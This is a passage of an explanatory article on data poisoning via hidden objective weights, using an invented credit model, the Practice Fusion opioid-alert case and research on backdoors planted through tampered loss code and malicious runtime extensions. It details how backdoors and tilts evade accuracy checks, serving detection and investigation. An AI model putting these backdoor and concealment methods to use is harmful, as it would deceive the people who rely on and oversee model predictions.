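# Data poisoning through hidden objective weights in predictive systems: detection, prevention and trust

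## What a predictive system optimises and how a hidden party can change it

A predictive system uses known facts to estimate an unknown outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay. It learns to do this from past cases. Data poisoning means deliberately altering those cases, their outcomes or how much each case counts, in order to change what the system learns. A few numbers in the data, code or settings determine how much each case counts, and anyone who can edit them can make the predictions serve an undisclosed interest while the accuracy looks normal. Here, the hidden party is whoever causes such a change, whether an intruder, an insider, a supplier or a secret sponsor. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call the result an integrity violation in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a classification of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The term means that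 the system's predictions follow the attacker's objective instead of the intended one.

### A lender's model

Suppose a lender wants to predict default and has records of past loans. Here are four invented ones.

| Loan | Income | Earlier missed payments | Late fees paid on this loan | Outcome | Predicted chance of default | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $52,000 | 0 | $0 | repaid | 10% | 0.105 |
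| B | $31,000 | 3 | $90 | defaulted | 60% | 0.511 |
| C | $44,000 | 1 | $240 | repaid | 30% | 0.357 |
| D | $38,000 | 0 | $0 | defaulted | 15% | 1.897 |

The rows are the training data. Income and missed payments are the features, the facts the lender has when someone applies. The outcome is the label, which is what the model predicts. The model is a formula that turns features into a probability of default, and the numbers in it are the model parameters. A large neural network has billions of parameters, but a simple formula such as a logistic regression needs three here, one for each feature and a constant.

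The objective function defines which parameters count as good. It is the quantity that training makes as small or as large as possible, and it is called the loss when training minimises it. A common loss for one record is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual outcome. The model gave loan A a 90% chance of repayment and the borrower repaid, so the loss is 0.105. It gave loan D a 15% chance of default and the borrower defaulted, so the loss is 1.897. Training adjusts the parameters, recomputes the total loss over all records, and repeats until the total stops falling.

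The lender then turns probabilities into decisions with a threshold, refusing anyone whose predicted chance of default exceeds, say, 20%. It might choose that figure because a default loses four times as much as a repaid loan earns, so lending is profitable on average only when the chance of default is below one in five. The threshold is not part of the model, so someone can change it, and with it the lender's decisions, without changing any predictions.

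Real models for predicting loan defaults make many mistakes even when nobody has tampered with them. A respectable model of loans between private individuals in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) classified 82.6% of about 62,600 test loans correctly. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer, was 0.906. Because about four-fifths of the loans were repaid, a rule that predicts repayment for everybody would have come within three percentage points of the model's accuracy. Only 54% of the 17,258 loans that the model flagged as likely defaults did default. A hidden change that pushed 300 of these borrowers across the threshold would change accuracy by half a percentage point at most.

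### Objective weights and a second target

The total loss need not treat all records alike. Write θ for the model parameters, ℓᵢ(θ) for the loss on record i, and wᵢ for the amount that record i counts:

L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

Each wᵢ is a sample weight, an objective weight attached to a single record. Objective weights can also apply to a class (such as all defaulters), to a group, or to a whole term of the objective. They have legitimate uses. Lenders can raise the weight of defaulters when defaults are rare, and statisticians use weights to correct a sample that does not match the population. *Sampling and Loss Weights in Multi-Domain Training* (Salmani, Worah and colleagues, 2025) shows that in linear regression the best weight for a data source is inversely proportional to the variance of the noise in its labels. So weights in a training script are not a sign of tampering. In scikit-learn,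 a widely used machine-learning library, a record that has both a sample weight and a class weight counts by the product of the two, according to the library's *Glossary of Common Terms and API Elements*, so both are needed to know the objective.

Now add a second term:

L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ(θ) + λ Σᵢ mᵢ(θ)

Here mᵢ(θ) measures how badly the model does on record i against some other target, and λ is an objective weight that sets how much this target counts. When λ is zero, training optimises only the declared objective, which the lender approved and documented. If someone raises λ without the lender's knowledge, training also optimises a hidden objective.

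Programmers call both wᵢ and θ "weights", which causes confusion in an investigation. Training uses the objective weights wᵢ to produce the model parameters θ. A finished model file holds the parameters and may keep a class weight among its settings, but it does not normally keep the sample weights, so someone who has only the file cannot look up what the training rewarded.

The second target might be late fees. Suppose the company that collects the lender's payments keeps these fees and also trains the model. Its ideal customer is C, who repeatedly pays late but does pay in the end. The model gives C a 30% chance of default, so the lender would refuse the loan. The collector would therefore gain from a second term that penalises high default predictions for people who go on to pay late fees. This makes late fees an exploitative target, an outcome that profits the hidden party at the expense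 of the people the model scores.

This target is worth a lot of money. In *The Consumer Credit Card Market* (2025), the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) reported $17.0 billion in late fees for 2024 on the cards it tracked. Cardholders with the lowest credit scores held about 14% of accounts and paid 40% of the fees, while those in the two highest score bands held 59% of accounts and paid 7.8%. A lender using a good default model therefore turns away many of the people who pay these fees.

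Card issuers already weigh the two targets against each other. Ru and Schoar (2020), in *Do credit card companies screen for behavioural biases?*, analysed more than 1.3 million card offers that US households received between 1999 and 2016. They found that offers to less-educated consumers relied more heavily on late fees and similar back-loaded charges, even after controlling for income and credit score. When states made unemployment insurance more generous, which lowers the risk of default, late fees in the offers rose by 2.7%. Nobody tampered with a model to produce these offers, but an issuer that knowingly builds fee income into its own model also has an exploitative target. Whether that target counts as hidden depends on what the model's users know.

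### Why a changed weight is data poisoning

If the weight of loan C is raised from 1 to 3, its contribution to the loss rises from 0.357 to 1.070, and the total for the four loans rises from 2.87 to 3.58. Entering loan C three times with a weight of 1 gives the same total. The two totals are equal for any parameters, because 3ℓ = ℓ + ℓ + ℓ, so the same parameters minimise both. A weight of 0 has the same effect as deleting the record.

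The equivalence between weighting a record and copying it is old and uncontroversial. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (2008) mentions it in passing, and *Fast Optimization of Weighted Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) uses it. The 2022 method scales and rounds the weights to whole numbers, copies each record that many times, and then runs faster software for unweighted data. The match is approximate because of the rounding, but it is close if rounding barely changes the weights.

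Suppose the second term in the objective, the collector's, adds the loss that each record would have if its label were "repaid", but only for borrowers who paid late fees. With λ set to 2, this has the same effect as adding two copies of the record for C, who did repay, and two falsely labelled copies of the record for B, who defaulted. Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning as control over part of the training data through inserted or modified samples, and an inserted objective weight has the same effect as inserted samples. If the weight is in a column of the data, changing it is data poisoning in the plain sense. If a line of the training software computes the weight, the change is code poisoning, which can have an identical effect on the loss but may require access to different files.

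The equivalence between weighting a record and copying it has limits that matter to anyone trying to reproduce a suspect model. Removing duplicate records during data cleaning reduces three copies of C to one but leaves a weight of 3 unchanged. A search for duplicates will also miss the weight. Software can break the equivalence too. As of version 1.8, scikit-learn's developers acknowledge that some of the library's methods do not implement it correctly, and that it holds only on average for methods with a random element.

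Random batches cause a subtler difference between weighting a record and duplicating it. Neural networks usually train by stochastic gradient descent, which takes a small random batch of records, shifts the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch, and repeats. A record with weight 3 contributes three times as much to the update whenever it is drawn, while three unweighted copies contribute the normal amount each but are drawn three times as often in total. The average effect is the same, but weighting makes the updates noisier, and the noise can change the final parameters.

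An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, built a model with one parameter and two places where training could settle, a better one at +1 and a worse one at −1. The group of records that favoured +1 made up 60% of the population but only 10% of the data, so each of its records needed a weight of 6. With weights, a run that started at 1.1 ended up at −1 after a few steps. With resampling, which drew that group 60% of the time, a run that started further away, at 2.0, stayed near +1. The results differ because, according to the paper's stability formula, each step at the step size they used multiplies the expected squared distance from +1 by 1.30 with weights and by 0.55 with resampling. The model is a toy built to show the effect, but resampling also worked better in their regression and classification experiments.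 Someone who retrains a model with copies of records instead of weights should expect a similar model, but sometimes a quite different one.

A weight can also be hidden in how batches are sampled. Salmani and colleagues distinguish loss weights, which scale a group's loss, from sampling weights, which set how often its records enter a batch. In their set-up, the code averages the loss within each group before combining the groups, so the sampling weights affect only the noise in the loss estimate. If the code instead averages over the whole batch, drawing a group twice as often doubles its weight relative to the others, and this change does not appear in the loss function.

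Finally, the effect of loss weights can fade during training. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) found that deep networks trained with very different loss weights moved towards similar solutions over time, whereas removing records had a lasting effect. A smaller replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), had broadly similar results. The likely reason is that a big enough network eventually fits every training record almost perfectly, and tripling a near-zero loss still leaves it near zero. I would not rely much on this as a defence.

 

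Developers usually make three or four passes over the data when they adapt the language model BERT to a task. In the 2018 experiments, the effects of the more extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle. A lender's logistic regression on noisy loan data never fits every record, so the weights keep their full effect.

### Damage, tilt and backdoor

Tampering with the objective can make a model worse for everyone. Vassilev and colleagues call this availability poisoning and note that it usually shows up in standard performance figures. A hidden party who wants to profit from the predictions would gain little from it, because a lender will soon replace a model that fails.

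A constant tilt suits such a party better because it moves some group's scores in the profitable direction every time the model runs, without further action from anyone. The late-fee term is a tilt, and its size depends on λ and on how many fee payers are in the data. The nearest category in the taxonomy is subpopulation poisoning, which affects everyone who shares certain features and requires poisoned records in proportion to the group's size. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, describes a version for credit scoring in which attackers invert the loan-default labels of chosen past borrowers, so that the model approves risky loans or refuses sound applicants.

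The affected group can be as small as one person. Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested two models that predict directly from a table of labelled rows, without training on it. In tables of up to 2,400 rows, replacing one row with a copy of the target's row under the wrong label reversed on average 53% of previously correct predictions for the target in one model and 65% in the other. Three such rows reversed almost all of them. Copies with the true label reversed almost none, so the false label caused the reversals, and performance on other rows hardly changed. Among conventionally trained models, the attack almost always worked on a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) and hardly ever on a logistic regression. A formula with few parameters cannot adjust to fit a single record, so a hidden party would have to change many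 records to shift the lender's regression.

A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The lender's model might score everyone properly except applicants who give a certain employer code, whom it always rates as safe. A backdoored model behaves normally on clean inputs (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*), so it will pass a test on ordinary applications unless one of them happens to contain the trigger. This secrecy takes extra work, because someone has to put the trigger into a live application, while a tilt operates on its own.

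### What an investigation has to establish

Someone who suspects a hidden objective needs to find out whether training pursued a different objective from the declared one, who changed it, and which outputs the change affects. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A class weight left over from an old experiment produces the same loss as an identical weight planted by a hidden party, so we can establish mathematically that the objective changed, but not who changed it or why. A model trained on the changed objective can also still make the right decision in most cases. If the change lowers C's predicted chance of default from 30% to 19%, C gets a loan that the lender would have refused under the declared objective. If it lowers B's from 60% to 45%, the lender refuses B either way, and the change matters to B only if the lender uses the score for something else, such as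 setting an interest rate.

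## A documented case: opioid alerts in Practice Fusion's medical records software

US court records document a real case in which a sponsor influenced software that doctors trusted, much as the invented fee collector tilts the lender's model. Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors free software for keeping patients' records. From July 2016 to spring 2019, the software showed them alerts about pain. Purdue Pharma, which makes OxyContin, had paid for the alerts and helped design them because it wanted doctors to prescribe more of its opioids.

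People wrote the alert rules by hand and nobody trained a model, so this was not data poisoning. The software only compared pain scores and diagnoses with fixed criteria and opened a menu, though some journalists presented the case as one about artificial intelligence, as in Bloomberg Law's *Opioid Case Spotlights Use of AI for Health-Care Fraud* (2020). There was no break-in either, because Practice Fusion proposed the deal itself. The doctors and their patients did not know about it. The case is useful here because the two companies left a detailed written record of how a sponsor used its marketing budget to get its aim built into a decision system.

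Practice Fusion accepted the account in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020) as true. That document refers to Purdue only as "Pharma Co. X". Prosecutors later named Purdue in the department's *Information*, which set out the criminal charges against the company.

### From the pitch to the contract

Practice Fusion earned money by selling drug companies sponsorship of clinical decision support alerts, which suggest a test, an assessment or a treatment while a doctor has a patient's record open. Practice Fusion began talks with Purdue in autumn 2013. Early on, the companies considered a tool to screen patients for the risk of opioid abuse, but they dropped it. By March 2015, doctors had become wary of opioids and were prescribing lower doses, which was a commercial problem for Purdue.

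On 31 March 2015, Practice Fusion's staff went to Purdue's headquarters and offered to base a pain alert on the "brand objectives" of Purdue's three extended-release opioids, which release the drug over many hours. The objectives included targeting patients with no earlier opioid prescription and patients on immediate-release opioids, which were less dangerous but earned Purdue less. Purdue confirmed that it wanted to target both groups.

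Practice Fusion then modelled what the alert would be worth to Purdue. The April 2015 version of the model predicted 2,777 additional patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in additional opioid revenue, and the company calculated a return of 5.8 to 7.8 times Purdue's cost. Its director of national accounts told colleagues to leave the return out of the written proposal and explain it to the client in person. A colleague who later asked for the file called it the "pricing model", then joked about not calling it the ROI (return on investment) spreadsheet.

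Purdue's marketing staff made a more cautious estimate than Practice Fusion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice charges. They expected 22,500 patients to switch to extended-release opioids and a return of two to one on about $1 million. They later cut the expected return to 1.31 to one. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile, since Practice Fusion's implies $3,000 to $4,000 in revenue per additional patient and Purdue's implies about $90. They are therefore poor evidence of what the alerts would do, though they are good evidence of what both companies wanted.

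Marketing staff for all three brands attended the next presentation, in September 2015. Practice Fusion had included a research study in the proposal, partly to make the deal look like a medical project. The day after the presentation, a Practice Fusion employee wrote that the product managers did not care about the study and that he had promised to judge success by measures including switches from immediate-release to extended-release drugs. An internal Purdue summary listed "Increase in ERO [extended-release opioid] prescribing" as the key performance indicator. Each brand's marketing budget covered an equal share of the cost.

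Under the contract, which took effect on 1 March 2016, Purdue agreed to pay $959,700, of which $144,600 was for an analysis of past records and $815,100 for work on the alerts. The companies also promised to follow national evidence-based guidelines and not to encourage the use of any Purdue product. These promises are the nearest thing in this case to a declared objective, and they were false. The notes of the companies' first design call defined success as increased prescriptions of extended-release opioids, and specifically Purdue's, with the word "appropriately" in capitals.

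### How the alerts worked

Purdue's director of eMarketing, who was not a physician, reviewed Practice Fusion's drafts. In January 2016 the director asked for a box that doctors could tick to record that they had started a patient on an extended-release opioid, and hoped this would make them reconsider the patient's therapy at a later visit. Five days later Practice Fusion sent back a draft with extended-release opioids among the treatment options. Its chief medical officer, who had no experience treating pain or prescribing these drugs, approved the change. In April, Purdue asked for a menu of the treatments in a *New England Journal of Medicine* article, plus opioids. The article carried a warning that it was not meant as clinical instruction for treating chronic pain.

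The software went live around 6 July 2016 with three alerts:

- One prompted the doctor to record a pain score from 0 to 10.
- Another suggested a Brief Pain Inventory, a questionnaire about the severity and effects of pain. It appeared if the patient had at least two scores of 4 or more within three months, or a diagnosis of chronic pain.
- The last prompted the doctor to create a follow-up plan. It appeared if the patient had reported pain of 4 or more twice within four months, or had chronic pain and a completed inventory.

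The doctor filled in the plan from an alphabetical drop-down menu of nine entries, including physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers, surgery, referral to a specialist and "Opioid Therapy (short-acting, long-acting/extended release)". The menu contained no brand name, and the doctor could choose any entry. The bias lay in which patients triggered the menu and which treatments it listed. Suppose a patient has a sprained ankle in March and a toothache in May, and rates the pain at 4 each time. The software would prompt the doctor for a plan and offer extended-release opioids as an option, although neither complaint is chronic.

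Staff at both companies had read the opioid guideline that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published in March 2016, almost four months before the launch. The alerts departed from it, and from other guidance, in ways that the U.S. Department of Justice statement of facts lists in detail:

| Guidance | What doctors should do | How the alerts worked |
|---|---|---|
| CDC guideline | Start with immediate-release opioids | The menu offered extended-release opioids even for patients new to opioids |
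| CDC guideline | Reserve extended-release opioids for severe, continuous pain, after at least a week of daily immediate-release opioids | Two scores of 4 out of 10 were enough to bring up the menu |
| CDC guideline | Prefer treatments without drugs or without opioids | The menu gave all treatments equal standing |
| Approved label of Purdue's leading opioid | Use it only where the alternatives are inadequate | The software did not check whether the doctor had tried any |
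| Federal quality measure attached to the contract | Record a follow-up plan whenever an assessment finds pain | The software prompted for a plan only if the pain was chronic or repeatedly reached the threshold |

By the end of November 2016, the alerts had appeared during 21 million visits, involving 7.5 million patients and 97,000 health care providers. By spring 2019, the software had issued about 230 million of them, so Purdue's payment came to less than half a cent per alert.

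The expected gain was small compared with these numbers. Practice Fusion expected 2,777 additional patients, or one for every 35 providers, and Purdue expected 22,500, or about one for every four. Hardly any doctor could have noticed a change that small in their own prescribing. The Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020) reports that a dermatologist near Atlanta who had used the software for five years did not recall seeing such an alert.

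### Discovery and settlement

Practice Fusion did not report the scheme. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020), the company told the government several times that it had found nothing troubling, and it tried to limit the documents it handed over. In November 2018 federal prosecutors in Vermont told the company they did not consider it cooperative, and they pursued part of the investigation covertly. Practice Fusion did not remove the alerts that drug companies had paid for until prosecutors told it in spring 2019 that they were ready to bring charges.

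Christina Nolan, the US attorney for Vermont, said that investigators in her office discovered the case, but she did not say how, according to the Associated Press' *US attorney announces $145M settlement in opioid case*. The public record therefore does not show whether a tip, a document or an anomaly in the data led them to it. Allscripts, a larger health software company that bought Practice Fusion in February 2018, said that the conduct predated its purchase. The deal with Purdue did predate the purchase, but the alerts ran for more than a year after it.

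In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, made up of a criminal fine of $25.4 million, forfeiture of the $959,700 that Purdue had agreed to pay it, and $118.6 million to settle civil claims. Prosecutors charged it with two felonies, taking kickbacks and conspiring to do so, and agreed to drop the charges after three years if it kept to the terms of the agreement. It was the first criminal case against a vendor of electronic health records, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*.

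Some of the terms dealt directly with concealment. Practice Fusion had to publish the documents behind the scheme, and more than 400 went online that April, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Vermont's *Public Repository of Documents Relating to Practice Fusion, Inc.’s Resolution* (2020). An independent oversight organisation had to approve every sponsored alert before release. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Oversight Organization Mandate Addendum* (2020) required the organisation to use medical experts with no financial connection to the sponsor and to ensure that the alerts were "commercially neutral". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Additional Compliance Terms* (2020) required the company to keep every version of its code that it relied on in government testing or certification.

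The oversight organisation responsible for independent approval soon resigned. In August 2021 prosecutors alleged that Practice Fusion had not given the organisation adequate access to information and witnesses, had not paid some of its expenses, and had not replaced it. Practice Fusion denied this. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement & Release Agreement* (2022), it agreed to pay $200,000 and to remain under the existing terms for another eleven weeks, until April 2023, without admitting a breach.

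Purdue pleaded guilty to three felonies. In April 2026 a federal judge in New Jersey ordered it to pay a fine of $3.544 billion and forfeit another $2 billion, according to *Purdue Pharma Sentenced In Criminal Case Stemming From Role In Opioid Crisis* (Mealey's, 2026). The sentence cleared the way for the company to dissolve (Mulvihill, 2026, *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve*). The size of these penalties is weak evidence about the alerts, because only one of the three charges concerned them. The others concerned payments to doctors and Purdue's dealings with the Drug Enforcement Administration.

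### Admissions and allegations

Practice Fusion admitted that it took money to design alerts intended to raise Purdue's sales, that Purdue's marketers helped design them, and that the alerts were inconsistent with medical guidelines. It also admitted that providers who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. It did not admit that the alerts caused the difference, which could also arise because doctors who treat more patients in pain would receive more alerts.

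Prosecutors claim in their charges against Purdue that the alerts led to tens of thousands of additional prescriptions. But Practice Fusion's agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice expressly excludes this claim from the company's admissions unless the company breaks the agreement and fails to fix the breach.

The civil settlement covered more than the Purdue deal. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, the government alleged that Practice Fusion made fourteen such arrangements with drug companies between November 2013 and August 2017, and that it let sponsors choose the guidelines, set the criteria for an alert and sometimes write the text. It also alleged that the company obtained government certification by misrepresenting what its software could do. Practice Fusion admitted only the opioid arrangement. No court has tested the allegations about the other thirteen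 or the certification.

### What an investigator could have seen

A doctor with access to the software could have made most of the comparisons in the table above, because the menu was on the screen and the CDC guideline and the drug's label were public. The doctor would have seen that the alerts departed from medical advice in a way that favoured one class of drug, but could not have told why, because a careless designer could have produced the same menu.

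Purdue's involvement was partly public too. In 2017, researchers from Purdue and Practice Fusion announced a study of an online pain tool with the same features, covering roughly 13 million patients. The Los Angeles Times found the announcement when it tried to identify the unnamed manufacturer. An outsider could therefore have learned that an opioid maker had an interest in the alerts, but not that its marketing departments had paid for them or what they hoped to gain.

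The published results were misleadingly reassuring. According to the U.S. Department of Justice charges, the companies presented a poster at a public symposium showing that the share of care plans with opioid therapy had fallen from 33.1% to 20.2%. They did not report actual prescriptions or look at extended-release opioids separately. Since the menu had one entry for both extended-release and other opioids, a switch from one kind to the other would not change the count of menu choices. The alerts also greatly increased the number of care plans. If that number rose by more than 64%, more plans included opioids than before, despite the lower share.

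An investigator inside the companies could have looked for evidence in the plan for measuring the alerts' results. In April 2016 a doctor employed by Purdue noted that the alerts could increase the use of extended-release opioids and that the company must not appear to be directing therapy. After he raised his concerns again in June, Purdue changed the analysis to compare drugs by compound, so that it no longer focused on switches to extended-release drugs or on sales of Purdue's products. The alerts' triggers and menu, which were meant to produce those switches and sales, did not change. An investigator who compared the two versions of the plan would have seen that Purdue had stopped measuring the result it was paying for.

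Interest in that result continued, and for a meeting in December 2016 Purdue asked Practice Fusion to show how prescribing of extended-release opioids changed with the alerts. Practice Fusion reported a general shift towards these drugs. It also reported that only 39% of patients on them had less pain afterwards, the lowest figure for any treatment it compared. Doctors may have given the drugs to the patients who were hardest to treat, so the figure does not prove that the drugs worked badly. It should still have worried anyone whose aim was to relieve pain, but the companies left the alerts unchanged.

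The incriminating evidence was in the record of who requested each edit to the specification, who approved it and whose budget paid for it. Comparing the software with its specification would have shown no discrepancy, because the specification already included the sponsor's edits.

A reviewer also had to get that record from someone other than the project's staff. At the December meeting, a Purdue lawyer objected that the alerts had not received a proper legal review and considered pausing them. The Practice Fusion director who had told colleagues to keep the projected return out of the proposal then gathered the documents for the review. Those documents did not explain the commercial objective. In July 2017, almost two years before the alerts ended, a Purdue researcher suggested that a compliance colleague ask the marketing department for the original proposal, and specifically for anything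 on increasing opioid sales.

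## Who could have changed the objective: points of access in the training process

Purdue had no access to Practice Fusion's code, but its marketing staff sent requests to people who did, and those people made the edits. The first task in investigating a trained model is therefore to list everyone who can change anything that shapes its predictions, and everyone whose requests they carry out.

The table below does this for the lender's model. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so it changes if anyone edits the file.

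| Point of access | Likely holders of write access | Trace that a change leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and sample weights | Data engineers, the company that supplies the repayment records, labelling contractors | The training table no longer matches the source records; the database log may show who edited it |
| Loss code | The developers who train the model, and anyone who can approve their changes | A dated entry in the code's version history, under the name of an account |
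| Settings files | The same developers, and staff who schedule training runs | An entry in the version history, or only a line in the run's log if someone typed the value in at the start |
| Shared libraries | Outside maintainers, and whoever chooses which version to install | A checksum that differs from the official release, unless the official release is itself the tampered one |
| Training loop, including the software that draws batches and updates the parameters | Developers, administrators of the computers, suppliers of add-ons for particular chips | Sometimes nothing in any file; a replay of the run gives different parameters |
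| Saved models | Storage administrators, deployment staff, the supplier of a downloaded model | A checksum that differs from the one recorded when training ended |
| Thresholds applied after prediction | Credit-policy staff, operators of the decision software | A changed setting; the approval rate moves while the scores stay the same |

The same name can appear in several rows. The company that collects the lender's payments also supplies the late-fee records and trains the model, so it has access to everything except the threshold.

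A list of who could have changed the objective will be too short if it is based on job titles. It will leave out automated accounts that run nightly jobs, former employees whose accounts still work, and coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent often has the same permissions as its user. A developer who can edit the lender's loss code will therefore often have an agent that can edit it too.

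The traces are only as reliable as the people who keep them. A version history records which account made a change, but someone other than its owner may have been using it. An administrator can often rewrite the history or switch off a log, so the best copy to work from is one held by someone who does not appear elsewhere on the list.

Thresholds are easy to forget because they are outside the model. If someone raised the lender's threshold from 20% to 31%, C would get a loan, just as if a hidden late-fee term had lowered C's score to 19%. But so would every other applicant between 20% and 31%, including people who never pay late fees, and the lender would probably notice the extra loans and defaults. A separate threshold for one group would be much more selective, and nobody could find it by examining the model.

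Duddu and colleagues divide the people around a model into eight roles and treat five of them as able to poison it: the data owner, data provider, code provider, model provider and model trainer. The five exclude the service provider, which makes sense for a survey of poisoning, but the lender's list has to include that role because whoever runs the service may be able to replace the saved model or change the threshold.

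### Tampered loss code

Most research on poisoning before 2020 assumed that the attacker could alter the training data or the finished model. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) introduced a threat model in which the attacker can change only the code that computes the loss. This attacker knows the task and the general kind of data, but never sees the data itself, the training run or the resulting model. An outside contributor to a shared library would be in this position.

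The tampered code replaces the ordinary loss with a combination of two:

ℓ = α₀ ℓₘ + α₁ ℓₕ

Here ℓₘ is the loss on the main task, ℓₕ is the loss on the hidden task, and α₀ and α₁ are objective weights that add up to 1. Dividing by α₀ does not change which parameters minimise the loss, so this is again the lender's objective plus a second term, weighted by λ = α₁/α₀. To compute ℓₕ, the code makes altered copies of the training records during training and gives them the labels the attacker wants. The copies exist only in memory, so a search of the stored training data would find nothing wrong.

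An attacker who cannot see the training run will struggle to choose fixed values of α₀ and α₁, because the right balance depends on the data and the model, and the attacker has neither. If α₁ is too small, the model never learns the hidden task. If it is too large, the model does badly at the main task and its owner looks for the cause. The attacker cannot try again, because somebody else already has the code. The two tasks also require different outputs for the same altered records, and the best balance between them may shift during training. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's code therefore recalculated the coefficients as training proceeded, using an existing method for balancing conflicting tasks.

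The paper compares fixed loss weights with weights recalculated during training, using a model that reads two-digit handwritten numbers and has hidden tasks of adding and multiplying the digits. With a fixed, equal weight on each of the three losses, the model read 94.5% of ordinary numbers correctly, against 96.0% with recalculated weights and 95.8% with no tampering. The paper's text puts the gap between the two approaches at 3% or more, but its table shows 1.6 points. With fixed weights, the model also learned the hidden tasks to 93% to 94% accuracy. The drawback of fixed weights is therefore mainly that a blind attacker cannot choose them, which is not a problem for an insider who can watch the runs and adjust a number. An investigator should look for fixed weights as well as for loss code that calculates its own.

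The paper's other experiments covered object recognition, face counting and film reviews. The arrows show accuracy without and with the tampered code.

| Main task | Hidden task | Main-task accuracy | Hidden-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise objects (trained from scratch) | Answer "hen" when a pattern of nine pixels is present | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
| Recognise objects (existing model, trained further) | The same, with the same pattern | 69.1% → 69.1% | 0% → 99% |
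| Recognise objects (existing model, trained further) | The same, with a single pixel | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
| Recognise objects (existing model, trained further) | The same, with a toy in the scene | 69.1% → 68.7% | 0% → 99% |
| Read two-digit numbers | Add or multiply the digits | 95.8% → 96.0% | 1% → 95% |
| Count the faces in a photo | Identify four particular people | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
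| Judge whether a film review is positive | Answer "positive" if the review names Ed Wood | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

Main-task accuracy never fell by more than 0.4 percentage points. Retraining a model with no hidden objective can easily shift accuracy by that much, so accuracy figures would not have exposed any of these changes. Identifying people was the hardest hidden task. More than 22,000 training photos showed none of the four targets, so the researchers had to give the rare targets more weight within the hidden loss, as a lender might legitimately do with rare defaults.

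The film-review experiment is the closest to the lender's problem, because nobody has to tamper with the input. Any reviewer who mentions Ed Wood, a director famous for bad films, unknowingly triggers the backdoor. (The starting figure of 53% is high presumably because about half the reviews were already positive.) In a credit model, an employer's name could be the trigger. The paper mentions résumé screening as a possible target.

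All of these are backdoors. The researchers did not try to skew a model's scores for a whole group, although the same two-term loss would describe that too. They also put the code into their own copy of the software, so the experiments do not show whether a reviewer would have caught it. They acknowledge that inspecting the code can reveal it.

Automatic tests would not have helped much in 2020. Three of the most popular libraries built on PyTorch, a standard toolkit for neural networks, had tests that checked only the shape of the loss, meaning whether it was a single number or a list of the right length, and not its value. For the four loans in the lender's table, the correct total is 2.87, and tripling the weight of C raises it to 3.58. Both are single numbers, so both pass a shape test, but a test that compares the total with 2.87 would catch the change. The libraries' tests may have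 changed since, but the lender can check its own in an afternoon.

The tampered code also used more time and memory than normal training, because it had to run the model additional times for each batch it attacked. An owner can recognise this only by knowing how much the run normally uses, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that many popular libraries have no such baseline.

### Tampering below the training code

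Training code passes its arithmetic to a runtime, a lower layer of software that carries out the calculations on the available chips. To support many kinds of chips, runtimes accept extensions from outside suppliers, and for speed they let these extensions work directly on the numbers in memory.

In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built a malicious extension for the widely used ONNX Runtime. They assume that the victim installs it as an ordinary package that promises faster training. It then runs with the user's permissions and can change the numbers that training uses to update the parameters. For the main attack, they also assume that a partner outside the company gets poisoned images into the training data and later shows the trigger to the finished model.

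With the extension installed, a single poisoned image was enough to create a backdoor. When the trigger was a white square, the backdoor worked on about 97% of test images in CIFAR-10, 95% in CIFAR-100 and 93% in ImageNet, three standard collections of labelled pictures. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than two percentage points. Without the extension, one poisoned image gave success rates of 0.3% or less.

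The extension did this by enlarging the poisoned image's effect on the parameters and presenting the image to the model many times. This affects training in much the same way as raising a sample weight and duplicating a record, except that no weight changes in any file and no duplicate appears in the data. Training could therefore optimize a different objective even if the lender's data, loss code and settings were exactly those it had approved.

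The paper also describes an attack that needs no partner, in which the extension recognises members of a chosen group during training and reverses their labels. This attack is closer to the bias that would profit the lender's fee collector.

An extension's access depends on the runtime. ONNX Runtime exposes the most during training, while PyTorch gives access only through documented points. TensorRT, a runtime for finished models, passes a plug-in only the inputs that the plug-in declares. An investigator should therefore ask which extensions were loaded during the run, as well as which packages were on the machine. A valid signature shows who published a package but does not limit what the package does to the numbers when it runs.

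I would treat the headline result with some caution. The backdoor experiments used image classifiers, mostly one small network, and the paper's description of the data seems inconsistent. It equates one image with 0.02% of the training set, which implies a set of 5,000, but CIFAR-10 normally has 50,000 training images. Either the experiments used a subset or the percentage is ten times too high.

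In the paper's detection tests, five malware scanners raised no alarm about the extension, but Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that no public scanning rules cover this kind of program, so the scanners had nothing to match it against. A detector based on summaries of the model's activity and timing did no better than guessing. The researchers suggest re-running a sample of training steps on an independent system but did not build or test this.

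### Hidden parties who work together

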